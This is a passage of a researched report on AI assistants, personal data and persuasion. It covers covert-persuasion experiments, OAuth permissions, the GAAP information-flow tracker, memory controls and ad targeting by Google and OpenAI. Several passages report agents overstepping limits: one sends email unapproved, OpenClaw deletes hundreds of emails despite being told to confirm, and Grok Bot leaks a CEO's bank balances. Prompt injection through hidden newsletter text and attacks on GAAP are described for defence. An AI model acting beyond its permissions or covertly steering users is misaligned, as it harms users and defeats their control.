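Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated exposure. They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and paid American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly split 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot. At the end, one of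 these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect that built up over time.

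Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, it had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. If the whole effect came through those conversations, it was about 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations for each person reached. That is only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

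This result may not apply to everything an assistant might promote. A provider that wants to change Joan's view of basic income has to find an excuse to mention it, but she raises hotels, loans and insurance herself. A smaller test on the same platform is a closer match for these topics. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those users' views of social media became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

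The experiment also came closer than the others to giving a model long-term knowledge of its users. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used an AI assistant to bring a "handoff document", in which that assistant set out their preferences and standing instructions for the new one. But the researchers didn't randomise who had one, so the results can't show whether the document made the chatbot more persuasive.

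### Why do the results conflict?

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. An AI with personal details can beat a human without them, tie with a human who also has them, or do no better than a neutral text, but none of these results shows what the details contributed. Chance explains some of the remaining conflict. The corrected interval from the GPT-4 debates is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one in *Levers*, so the two results are compatible. *Levers* deserves more weight because it was far larger and compared models with and without the details.

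A small average effect is also what one would expect if the same arguments work on most people. Tailoring helps only to the extent that different people respond best to different messages:

gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose an assistant is selling travel insurance, and half its users have a seriously ill relative. It can stress cancellation cover or lost luggage. The cancellation argument raises willingness to buy by 10 points on some scale for users with an ill relative and by 6 for the rest. The luggage argument raises it by 8 and 7 points respectively. If every user gets the cancellation argument, the average increase is 8 points. If each user gets the argument that works better for them, the average is 8.5, so knowing exactly which users have an ill relative adds half a point.

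Mistakes can wipe out that gain. If the assistant misjudges every user, each gets the weaker argument and the average falls to 7. If it misjudges a share *e* of users, the average is 8.5 − 1.5*e*. Once that share exceeds a third, the average drops below 8 and the assistant would do better to ignore the data. The penalty for mismatched donation appeals fits this pattern.

Researchers who study targeted advertising have long disagreed about how much people differ in what persuades them. The experiments with expert debaters suggest that a single fact-heavy approach works on many kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by demographics, politics and psychology into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI beat its human rivals by a statistically significant margin in 45 of them.

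Another common explanation is that the profiles contain too little information. A model that knows someone's age and party can infer little about what would change their mind on school uniforms. Salvi and colleagues expect personality traits or moral values to work better, and they may be right. But the profiles in *Levers* included people's own reasons for the opinion being discussed, which ought to be among the most useful things a persuader could know, and the gain was still under a point.

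Most of these experiments also gave the model only one attempt to persuade each person. An assistant with memory could, in principle, find out that an argument had failed and try another days later.

### What could an inbox add?

No published experiment appears to have given a model access to the real emails, chat history or long-term memory of some participants but not others, then measured the difference in what the two groups believed or bought.

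Researchers are, however, building components for personalized persuasion. *MERIT (2026)* describes a memory system for persuasion in insurance sales. For each customer persona, it keeps a summary of past conversations and running estimates of trust, price sensitivity and readiness to decide. It also records which tactics worked at each turn and how the persona negotiated over concessions. Before replying, the model retrieves the eight stored explanations most relevant to the current message. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles (2026)* addresses the related problem of predicting, from a person's history, how persuasive they will find a message. A provider could use such predictions to choose what its assistant tells someone, though a message they find persuasive may not change their mind.

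It seems safe to infer from the experiments that an assistant can be persuasive without access to a person's inbox, and that a short profile adds little when the assistant argues about public policy. The experiments don't show how much an inbox could add, because the researchers chose the topic, the position and the moment, and the model could use personal details only to decide how to argue. A system with access to Joan's inbox could also use it to decide what to offer her and when.

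Most people have no use for a high-interest loan on a given day, however well an assistant words the offer. A lender that can reach Joan just after her bank's refusal may not need a tailored argument. The 0.43-point figure doesn't measure the effect of that timing, which could be far larger. Another reason for caution is that the newest models in any experiment that varied personal details date from early 2025.

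A better experiment would recruit people who agreed to connect their real accounts, and give the assistant access to the accounts of a random half. Both halves would need identical instructions, which the heart-rate study lacked. In another group, the system could choose when to make an offer as well as how to word it. The researchers would record what people bought, and ask them a few weeks later whether they were glad they had bought it.

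## How can an assistant's access to personal data be limited?

Joan's assistant could have planned most of her weekend in Bergen from the hotel confirmation email alone. Giving it only that email would be an example of data minimisation, the rule that a system should receive and keep only the data needed for its task. Some laws require data minimisation, and engineers can put it into practice by limiting what an assistant may open, where the data may go next, who can see it during processing and what the system keeps afterwards.

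These limits can keep an assistant from getting the facts it would need to time an offer, but none of them would make its arguments much weaker.

### Narrower permissions

Many services let users link accounts through a standard called OAuth. Joan's email service shows her a list of scopes, and if she approves them, the assistant receives a digital key that opens only those. It never receives her password, and she can cancel the key later. Some people give an assistant their password instead, which lets it do almost anything they could do themselves. Bank of America has told its customers to stop sharing their passwords this way (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). Anthropic gives Claude much narrower access to users' bank accounts. Claude can go through a user's spending but can't see their bank password, mortgage rate or individual retirement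 account (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*).

A permission can also limit what the assistant may do and for how long. For the Bergen trip, Joan could in principle give the assistant read-only access to messages from the hotel and the airline until she flies home on 15 June. Few people would bother to work out these limits themselves. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, Miniscope, that computes the smallest set of OAuth scopes a task requires, then asks the user to approve them temporarily or permanently.

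When a permission expires, the assistant can't use it to read data that arrives later. If Joan had connected her inbox for a single task in January and the permission had ended when the task did, the assistant couldn't have read the message her brother sent months later.

Reading and acting need separate permissions, mainly because of prompt injection. An assistant that can only read might still show Joan the fraudster's link, but it can't pay anyone or forward her mail. Agents also act without permission even when nobody has attacked them. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that an assistant called Instinct had sent an innocuous email from her account without checking with her, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. She then disconnected her email from the assistant.

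Withholding a permission limits an agent more reliably than telling it to ask before acting, because the model may fail to follow an instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it deleted hundreds of her emails anyway. If the agent had been given read-only access, the email service would have rejected the deletions.

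Narrow permissions reduce unwanted influence from all four sources, because the provider, an advertiser, a badly trained model and a fraudster can exploit only the data the assistant can open. They don't prevent misuse of that data. With access to only a hotel confirmation, for example, the provider's system could still suggest rebooking through the provider's own travel service.

Limiting an assistant's access also means losing the help that comes from unexpected connections. An assistant that can read only travel mail will plan Joan's weekend without noticing that her father's treatment starts two days earlier. That news is in a message from her brother, which nobody would have listed as data needed to plan a holiday.

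### Why people approve too much

Permissions protect people only if people refuse those a task doesn't need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant, including on what it could share. Many struggled to set suitable permissions, and granting too much access and granting too little were both common.

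Permission requests are hard to design for assistants, partly because of their timing. Some systems ask for every permission at installation, but the data an assistant needs depends on what the user later asks it to do. An assistant also can't use a tool or file that isn't visible to it, so developers tend to give it access to everything. Other systems ask at the moment of use, as phones do before an app reads the user's location. This works for an app that needs one or two permissions, but booking a flight may require a name, date of birth, card number and travel dates, and people who get a prompt for each soon stop reading them.

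Wu and colleagues tried predicting which personal details users would let an assistant share, instead of asking them. Participants had decided what the assistant should share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. A language model predicted each person's remaining decisions from their earlier ones and from the choices of people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. With no history of the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four requests improved that by 10.8%.

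Even at 94.4% accuracy, about one decision in 18 is wrong, so an assistant that made 20 a day would make a mistake roughly every day. More fundamentally, the model learns to copy people's decisions, so if they share too much, it will share too much on their behalf. The participants also made these decisions about scenarios, with none of their own data at stake.

Some people don't want to delegate the choice at all. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, ran focus groups with experts and with 26 potential users recruited through a Dutch law faculty. The users liked the idea of a program that would spare them from reading privacy notices, but they didn't want it to decide anything without their approval, and they wanted to be able to overrule it. A program that asked for approval of every decision would bring back most of the prompts it was supposed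 to remove.

### Tracking data after the assistant has it

Permissions have another gap. In the autumn of 2026, Grok Bot, an AI agent made by SpaceXAI, posted chief executive Shane Mac's personal bank balances in his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The post also showed what he had been spending his money on. Tangermann (2026) reported the incident on 7 October in *Man Says He Was Mortified*.

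Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes bots that share a cloud computer and sign in to the user's apps. Both explanations could be right. Sharing the computer could have given an agent access to the bank balances, and the mix-up could have led it to send them to the wrong chat.

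A user might sensibly let an agent both read a bank account and post in Slack, since each permission has legitimate uses. The harm came from combining them. To prevent it, a system has to track data as it moves from one tool to the next, which computer scientists call information flow control. Stanley and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles and Google, have adapted this technique to AI assistants in a system named GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy).

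Suppose Joan's assistant runs inside GAAP and she asks it to check her in for her flight to Bergen. The airline needs her passport number.

1. The model writes a plan. GAAP gives it the names of Joan's private data items, such as "passport number", but not their values. The plan is a short program that looks up the passport number and date of birth and passes both to the airline's check-in tool.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It fetches the passport number from a private store, or asks Joan for it if the store doesn't have it, and attaches the label "passport number". Anything the plan computes from the number inherits the label.
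3. Before contacting the airline, the interpreter works out who would receive the data. It relies on annotations, short descriptions of each tool that anyone can inspect. For an email tool, the annotation names the person at the receiving address as the recipient.
4. The interpreter checks whether Joan has already allowed this recipient to have this item. She hasn't, so it pauses and asks her. It saves her answer for next time, unless she approves the transfer just once.
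5. The interpreter sends the data and records in a log that the airline now holds Joan's passport number.

In symbols, if *L* is the set of labels on the data in a call, *R* is the set of parties who would receive it and *P* is the table of Joan's answers, the call goes ahead only if

P(d, r) = allow, for every d in L and every r in R

The log becomes important when Joan asks the assistant to email the check-in confirmation to her brother. The airline produced that document, and her passport number may be on it. GAAP sees from the log that the airline has the number, so it puts the "passport number" label on the confirmation and asks Joan whether her brother may have it. If she refuses, her table of answers looks like this:

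| Private item | Recipient | Joan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passport number | Airline | Allow |
| Date of birth | Airline | Allow |
| Passport number | Her brother's email address | Deny |

GAAP also covers indirect leaks. For example, a plan might email one address if Joan's passport is British and another if it isn't. Neither email mentions her nationality, but anyone who sees which one arrives can tell whether she is British. GAAP therefore labels every step whose execution depends on private data, as well as the data itself.

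### What GAAP guarantees and what it costs

GAAP guarantees that private data reaches outside parties, including the company that runs the model, only with the user's permission. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, because the interpreter enforces the rule without relying on the model's judgement. It doesn't cover anything Joan types into the request, so she has to write "my passport number" rather than the number itself.

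Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none got private data out of GAAP. Each of the seven worked on some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked against an agent whose actions a second model had to approve, and five worked against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes a set of rules for each task. GAAP's design guarantees its result if the annotations are accurate and the software has no bugs, so its drawbacks are more informative.

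Across two standard collections of tasks, GAAP raised the average time per task from 28 seconds to 188 and the total cost of running the model from $28.25 to $80.78. It completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent in one collection and 10% fewer in the other, which has more unexpected turns. Some failures arose because the model had to write its instructions before seeing the data. In one task, it planned to use the latest email about resetting a certain password, and the system used a message from an unsafe sender.

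GAAP also asks the user a lot of questions. Over 100 tasks, it averaged 1.5 questions per task when it saved the user's answers and 3.8 when it didn't. Joan might well approve the fifteenth request of the day without reading it, and the guarantee would then protect a choice she hadn't really made. Stanley and colleagues suggest that a model could predict the user's answers, but the guarantee would then no longer be certain.

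GAAP does more against outsiders than against the other three sources of influence. If the hidden text in the fake hotel newsletter contained an instruction to send Joan's passport number to the fraudster, GAAP would pause and require her permission. The same text could still lead the assistant to recommend the fraudster's hotel, because GAAP protects only the secrecy of data. A sycophantic model could still flatter Joan. An advertiser couldn't receive her emails without her consent, but it wouldn't need them if she had let the provider's model read the bank's refusal.

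GAAP might have prevented the Slack post, since it would have asked Mac whether to let his colleagues see his bank balance. But it relies on tools that accept requests in a fixed format. SpaceXAI promotes Grok Bot's ability to sign in to websites that have no such interface and work there as a person would, which makes it much harder for any interpreter to track which data is sent where.

### Which details suit the task?

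GAAP enforces Joan's answers but doesn't help her choose them. One standard for choosing is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A description of a flow must specify whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Changing any of these can make a proper flow improper.

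An airline needs Joan's passport number for a flight to Norway but may not need it for a domestic one. Wu and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious travel tool could ask for passport numbers even on domestic flights. GAAP would allow this request if Joan had already agreed to give the airline the number, because her saved answer specifies the item and the recipient but not the purpose.

The same test separates good and bad uses of Joan's emails. Her brother wrote about their father's illness so that she could help. A warning that her trip clashes with the treatment serves that purpose, but passing the news to a travel insurer doesn't. The bank told her in confidence that it had refused her loan application, so selecting her for a lender's offer because of that refusal breaks the norm even if nobody at the lender sees the email. Contextual integrity therefore applies directly to what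 the provider and its advertisers do with data, while permissions and labels mostly don't. However, the provider would have to apply the test against its own commercial interest.

Software would also have to recognise the norms. Some evidence suggests that people share them. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants' decisions varied with context, but each person was fairly consistent within a context and often agreed with the others. A model with no history of the person was still wrong in about a third of cases, so shared norms settle only some decisions.

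Of the systems in the GAAP tests, Conseca comes closest to contextual integrity because it writes rules to suit the task. Users received only 0.2 questions per task because Conseca often approved disclosures as safe without consulting them, sometimes wrongly. It performed especially poorly against attacks that hid private data among actions that appeared to be intended.

A sensible compromise would be to let a model use context only to refuse requests, and to leave approval to the user and a strict tracker. A wrong refusal would usually just inconvenience Joan, whereas she can't take back a passport number once it has been shared. But a refusal could do more harm if the model decided that a relative's health was irrelevant to planning a holiday.

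### Private processing

The model still has to process Joan's data somewhere, usually on the provider's servers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in 2025 that agents' data was "almost certainly being sent to a cloud server", according to TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*.

End-to-end encryption prevents anyone between two phones from reading a message, but an assistant with access to either phone can still read it. ChatGPT's connection to Apple Messages is off by default, but Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that people who grant such access lose "many of the benefits" of encryption. The other people in the conversation don't get a choice, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that they may not know a chatbot is reading it.

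One way to limit access is to run the model on the user's own device. Another is to process the data on cloud servers built so that even the company operating them can't read it. Before sending anything to such a server, the user's phone requires cryptographic proof of the software running there. Apple introduced a system like this, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024.

Models small enough to run on a personal device are usually less capable than larger ones. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise sensitive topics in 1,300 messages. The better of two models that can run locally found 81.7% of the topics that human judges marked, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94.4%. Sealed servers can run large models, which avoids most of this loss, but users then have to trust the hardware and whoever checks the software.

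Private processing could keep Joan's emails away from human reviewers and out of training data, but it doesn't stop an assistant from sending them elsewhere by mistake. Stanley and colleagues make this point about systems that protect data only while a model is processing it. Such a system would not have prevented the Slack post, for example.

Running the model on the phone also does not prevent steering, because the provider still trains the model and writes the system prompt. A model on Joan's phone could read the bank's refusal, choose a lender from a list it had downloaded that morning, and make the same badly timed offer in the evening without her data leaving the phone.

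Sealing makes it harder for the provider to learn from Joan's reactions, unless the app reports her clicks and purchases. But it also keeps outsiders from seeing her conversations, so they can't notice that the assistant is steering her by repeatedly mentioning the same lender. Testers have to look for that pattern with invented users.

### What should an assistant remember?

A user may want advice about her father's illness without wanting the conversation saved. Xu and colleagues surveyed 146 people who had told an AI assistant something they later wanted it to forget. The researchers derived 15 categories from the 179 incidents they described, including health, money, family, negative self-image, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and feelings such as shame, fear and loneliness.

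Privacy laws don't usually single out that last group, yet it includes many of the weaknesses a manipulator would look for. Users may also draw fine distinctions, such as being happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job.

Existing controls handle such distinctions badly. A user can turn memory off, delete items one at a time or start a temporary chat, but choosing a temporary chat requires knowing in advance that the conversation will turn personal. Xu and colleagues heard from people who had shared more than they meant to while distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

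Their alternative, Fence, asks users once which of the 15 categories to protect, with all selected by default. A small local model then checks each message. If Joan writes that she is frightened about her father, Fence keeps that conversation out of the assistant's long-term memory and deletes it after 24 hours unless she changes the setting. The assistant can still use what she wrote to answer her.

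Fifteen people tried Fence and an ordinary memory system on the same task. Twelve found it easier to understand what Fence would remember and why, and on average they rated it more usable and trustworthy, though it didn't clearly reduce mental effort. Only three found the ordinary system's memory settings without help. Seven just asked the assistant to forget, and some of them were unsure whether it had.

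Fence could make an assistant considerably less useful. About a third of the labels that its local model applied in the 1,300-message test were wrong according to a majority of the judges, so it would often discard information worth keeping. Fence also excludes whole conversations, and one participant pointed out that a single remark could remove a chat containing months of unrelated work. Even a correct label could exclude something useful, such as a character's traumatic past that a novelist wants the assistant to remember.

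If less is stored about Joan's fears, a sycophantic model has less to exploit in later conversations, and an intruder has less to steal. This protects her less against the provider and its advertisers. Xu and colleagues deliberately exclude providers' internal practices, including training and staff access. Fence also covers only what Joan types, not her connected apps, so the assistant can still find her brother's message in her inbox next week, whatever her memory settings are.

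### Disconnecting is not deleting

In August 2026, the product founder Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it summarised her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* attributes this to copies that Instinct had kept for later searches. The incident shows that revoking access can leave old copies in place, as disconnecting an app from Gemini does. Instinct may no longer have had access to the account itself, since the last stored email reportedly dated from before she disconnected it.

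The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct wouldn't delete its records of his Gmail until the company added a deletion tool after public complaints. SC Media noted that the terms of service also gave the company a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, rules out selling users' information but allows the company to use some of it for personalised suggestions and to tell users about products that may interest them. The company could in principle have used Vo's old emails for those purposes after she thought she had left.

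People want better ways to deal with data they have already shared. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 Americans nine ideas for AI tools that would manage their privacy, and the three favourites all dealt with such data. But the participants who tried Fence preferred to keep information out in the first place, partly because they couldn't tell whether deletion had worked. One of them deleted both a conversation and the memories drawn from it, to "cover my bases", and still wasn't sure the information was gone.

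According to Jackson (2026), in *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, Google keeps each Gemini chat for 72 hours even if the user has turned off activity storage. Jackson also reports that Google can keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years after the user deletes them, without a link to the account.

Conclusions that an assistant draws from personal data are harder to delete than copies of the data. Suppose Joan deletes the bank's refusal email, but the assistant has already noted that she is short of money. The note contains none of the bank's words, so a search for the email's text won't find it. A system could solve this by recording which messages each note came from, much as GAAP's labels record where a value came from. Deleting a message would then delete every note that depended on it, and the assistant could draw new conclusions from the remaining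 messages.

Those new conclusions might be the same as the old ones. If Joan's inbox also holds an overdue bill and a receipt from a pawnbroker, the assistant will work out again that she needs cash. To prevent that, she would need a setting that forbids the inference itself, such as "draw no conclusions about my finances". This would weaken every source of influence that depends on knowing she is short of money, but it would also stop the assistant from suggesting a cheaper hotel.

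Training is even harder to reverse. Google may train its models on summaries of connected emails, and removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult without retraining it. If Google has trained a model on a summary of the email from Joan's brother, deleting the email won't undo that training.

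## Should data from a user's inbox be used for advertising?

Limits on access don't determine how a provider may use the data it is allowed to read. Joan may want her assistant to find a hotel booking in her inbox, but not want the bank's refusal, a few messages further down, to influence which ads she sees. Google kept the contents of Gmail out of its personalised advertising for almost nine years, but in October 2026 it made an exception for people who connect Gmail to its AI search features.

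### How Google changed its promise

Google used to scan the messages in free Gmail accounts to choose ads for their owners. Greene (2017), who ran Google's cloud business, announced in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* that Google would stop using or scanning consumer Gmail for "any ads personalization" later that year. Gmail still carried ads afterwards, but Google selected them in the same way as for its other products.

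Personal Intelligence reopened the question because it involves Search reading users' email. Before the policy changed, a journalist asked Google whether it was using the feature to target ads in ordinary searches. A spokesperson replied "that's not the case today", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it unacceptable that it took a journalist's question to find out how people's emails might be used to target ads.

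Until 16 October, Google's privacy policy ruled out "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". Google then added an exception, which Ghedin (2026) quotes in *Blink and you missed it*, beginning "unless you choose to make data from these services available". It covers anyone who opens that data to a Google product with personalised advertising. Another new sentence allows Search to process some of that data to personalise content, including ads. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* recounts Google's example of a user who asks about a hotel booking and gets suggestions for things to do nearby. Few people would object to those suggestions, but the same wording also covers an email from a bank.

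Some of Google's help pages still put the old promise first. The *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says near the top that personal data in Photos "is never used for ads", but gives the exception for people who connect Photos to Search several paragraphs later.

Google says it won't base ads "directly" on the Gmail inbox or the Photos library. But when Search answers a question, it may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from the user's emails, and Google says on its help page for Search that the "same info may be used to show you ads". So Google's ad system wouldn't search Joan's inbox for signs of debt. But if she asked AI Mode how to pay for a trip and it retrieved the bank's refusal while preparing its answer, a summary of the refusal could inform the next ad she saw. Google's summary of a brief email may be the email itself, so a two-line refusal might reach the ad system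 nearly unchanged.

The distinction still gives some protection, because it leaves out messages the system has never used in an answer. But Joan can't easily tell which those are, because the system selects what to retrieve.

In a statement that Ars Technica published on 23 October, Google stressed that connecting apps is entirely opt-in. That is accurate, but anyone who connected Gmail before 16 October did so under a policy that ruled out ads based on Gmail. The anoni.net community cites a 23 October report in The Verge that these people may now see ads based on their email and photos.

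Google also states that it doesn't show personalised ads based on sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health. That should keep the brother's message about their father out of Joan's ads. Debt isn't among those examples, but Google's separate rules for advertisers have long restricted targeting by financial hardship and may well stop the lender. Those rules would reassure Joan only if she knew about them.

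After a user disconnects Gmail, Search keeps the data it has already saved, and Shah found that Google warns users when they disconnect that it can still use this data for ads. To prevent this, users have to delete the data from their Search Services History. Sood (2026) points out in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that the data may remain there even after the user deletes the original email. Disconnecting also ends personalised answers in AI Mode, so users who object only to the ads lose those answers too.

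Users can get around this by using the Gemini app, which can read the same Gmail account. Google doesn't use data from the Gemini app for ads, according to Shah. That separation may become harder to follow, because users will soon be able to carry context from the Gemini app into AI Mode, Newsroom America reports. AI Mode can also read spending data from Google Wallet to suggest savings or ways to earn more credit card rewards, but the sentence about ads in Google's policy names only Drive, Gmail and Photos.

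### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI's main promise about advertising is answer independence, meaning that ads don't affect what the assistant tells the user. The company began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription. By October its ad programme had reached 89 countries.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that OpenAI published a technical description of the ad system that month. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a program first turns the conversation into search queries and looks for ads with a similar meaning, much as an assistant searches an inbox. A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the conversation and suggests ads. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant, break OpenAI's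 rules or have used up their budgets. An auction then picks the winning ad and sets the price. The ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The programs that choose the ad are separate from those that write the reply, so the reply still arrives on time if the ad system fails.

Personal data can affect the auction even though no advertiser sees it. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

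price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) / winner's relevance

Suppose Joan asks a free assistant how to get to her father's town next week, and ads are ranked by bid times relevance score. An airline bids $3 a click and scores 0.8, while a high-interest lender bids $4 and scores 0.5. The airline wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50 if she clicks. Now suppose the system also uses an email showing that her bank has just refused her a loan, and raises the lender's score to 0.9. The lender wins by 3.6 to 2.4 and pays about $2.67 if she clicks. The lender hasn't changed its bid or read her email, and the provider earns 17 cents more from the click.

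OpenAI doesn't publish its scoring formula, but it selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can ask it to optimise for purchases or other results instead of clicks. A system that predicts who will accept a loan would probably show more loan ads to people who are desperate for money, because they are more likely to accept.

### What ChatGPT's ad system knows

Accounts of the data used to choose ChatGPT's ads seem to conflict. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed the conversation's topic, past chats and past interactions with ads. But on 31 August, Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported that ads depended on the current topic, rough location and device type, and that earlier chats would count only if the user opted in.

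Geography probably explains the difference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced a launch in 31 European countries for the last week of August, days before Pogorelec's report. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Where they are available, the system has been able to use past chats and memory since February if the user has the relevant settings on. Users who turn personalisation off still see ads, but these are based only on the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location.

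Information from a user's email can enter the current conversation through the assistant's replies. When personalised ads are on, OpenAI's list of signals for choosing ads includes "personalized model responses". If Joan had linked her iCloud Mail and ChatGPT mentioned the refused loan while helping her to budget, that reply would become part of the conversation the system uses to choose an ad. A rule against reading the inbox to choose ads wouldn't prevent this unless it also covered what the assistant writes after reading it.

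OpenAI keeps ads out of temporary chats and away from sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. Joan should therefore see no ads when she asks about her father's treatment, but she may see them when she asks about money, because OpenAI accepts some financial advertisers that meet what it calls strict criteria.

### What answer independence leaves out

Separating the ad system from the model addresses the serious risk that an advertiser could pay to change the model's advice. ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ad below its reply unless the user shares it. If Joan asks whether she should take out a high-interest loan, the model can advise her not to, however much the lender has bid for ads.

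The lender's ad could still appear directly underneath the answer. Answer independence prevents the ad system from influencing the answer, but it lets information from the conversation reach the ad system. The promise prevents one form of steering without stopping anyone from exploiting the moment when Joan needs money.

Keeping advertising from influencing an assistant's answers also depends on the provider's restraint in training the model. A company that earns money from conversations about shopping could train its model to bring up purchases more often or to keep people talking, without involving any advertiser. OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. Running ads on separate software can't guarantee that it keeps either promise, because the incentive to break them comes from the company's income as a whole. Outside testers can check the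 model's answers for signs of such changes.

Ads that open a conversation are harder to reconcile with the promise. OpenAI already lets users message some advertisers through their ads, and the advertiser sees only what the user sends. Smartly, an advertising technology company working with OpenAI, wants to go further. On Meta's platforms, it runs ads that open a separate window where the user can chat with a shopping agent, and it credits the format with five times the sales of Meta's basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. The figure comes from a vendor, but it is plausible given how much more persuasive the single open conversation was than passing remarks in the eight-week persuasion experiment.

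A sponsored agent of this kind exists to sell, so nobody should expect its answers to be independent. Joan might forget this if it looks and writes much like the assistant she was just using. What the agent knows when the window opens also matters a great deal. If it starts with a summary of her situation rather than with nothing, Joan is talking to a salesman who has in effect read her mail.

### Meta and Anthropic

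Meta announced in October 2025 that it would begin using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise ads that December, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It excluded topics such as health, religion and political views. Google and OpenAI also allow conversations to inform ads, with exceptions for certain subjects.

Anthropic has rejected advertising in its assistant. According to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), Anthropic spent $14 million on a Super Bowl campaign with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Rejecting ads removes advertisers as a source of influence, though Anthropic still has an interest in selling subscriptions. Like Google's equally clear promise in 2017, this is a company policy, which Anthropic could change.

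### Who pays for a free assistant?

Running a large assistant is expensive. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing in 2025, against revenue of $20 billion. OpenAI argues that ads keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week. Without ads, it would have to charge more people, restrict the free version or find the money elsewhere.

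This argument is most persuasive for someone like Joan. Her bank has just refused her a loan, so she probably can't afford another monthly subscription, and she may need good advice on money and illness more than most people. If ads pay for that advice, a ban that made the free version worse would hurt her more than a wealthier user. Ads can also be useful in themselves. Joan needs a cheap fare to her father's town, and an airline with an empty seat would like to sell her one.

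But a case for advertising isn't yet a case for using the inbox. OpenAI launched in Europe with ads chosen without past chats or memory. Gmail stayed free for almost nine years after Google stopped scanning it for ads, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still earned 73% of its revenue from advertising in 2025. The relevant figure is the extra income from personal data:

value of inbox data to the provider = ad revenue with it − ad revenue without it

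No provider appears to have published that number. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put total ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, or about $1 a year for each weekly user. That amount will probably grow, because the business was then less than 200 days old and many of those users never saw an ad. How much of the revenue depends on personalisation is unknown.

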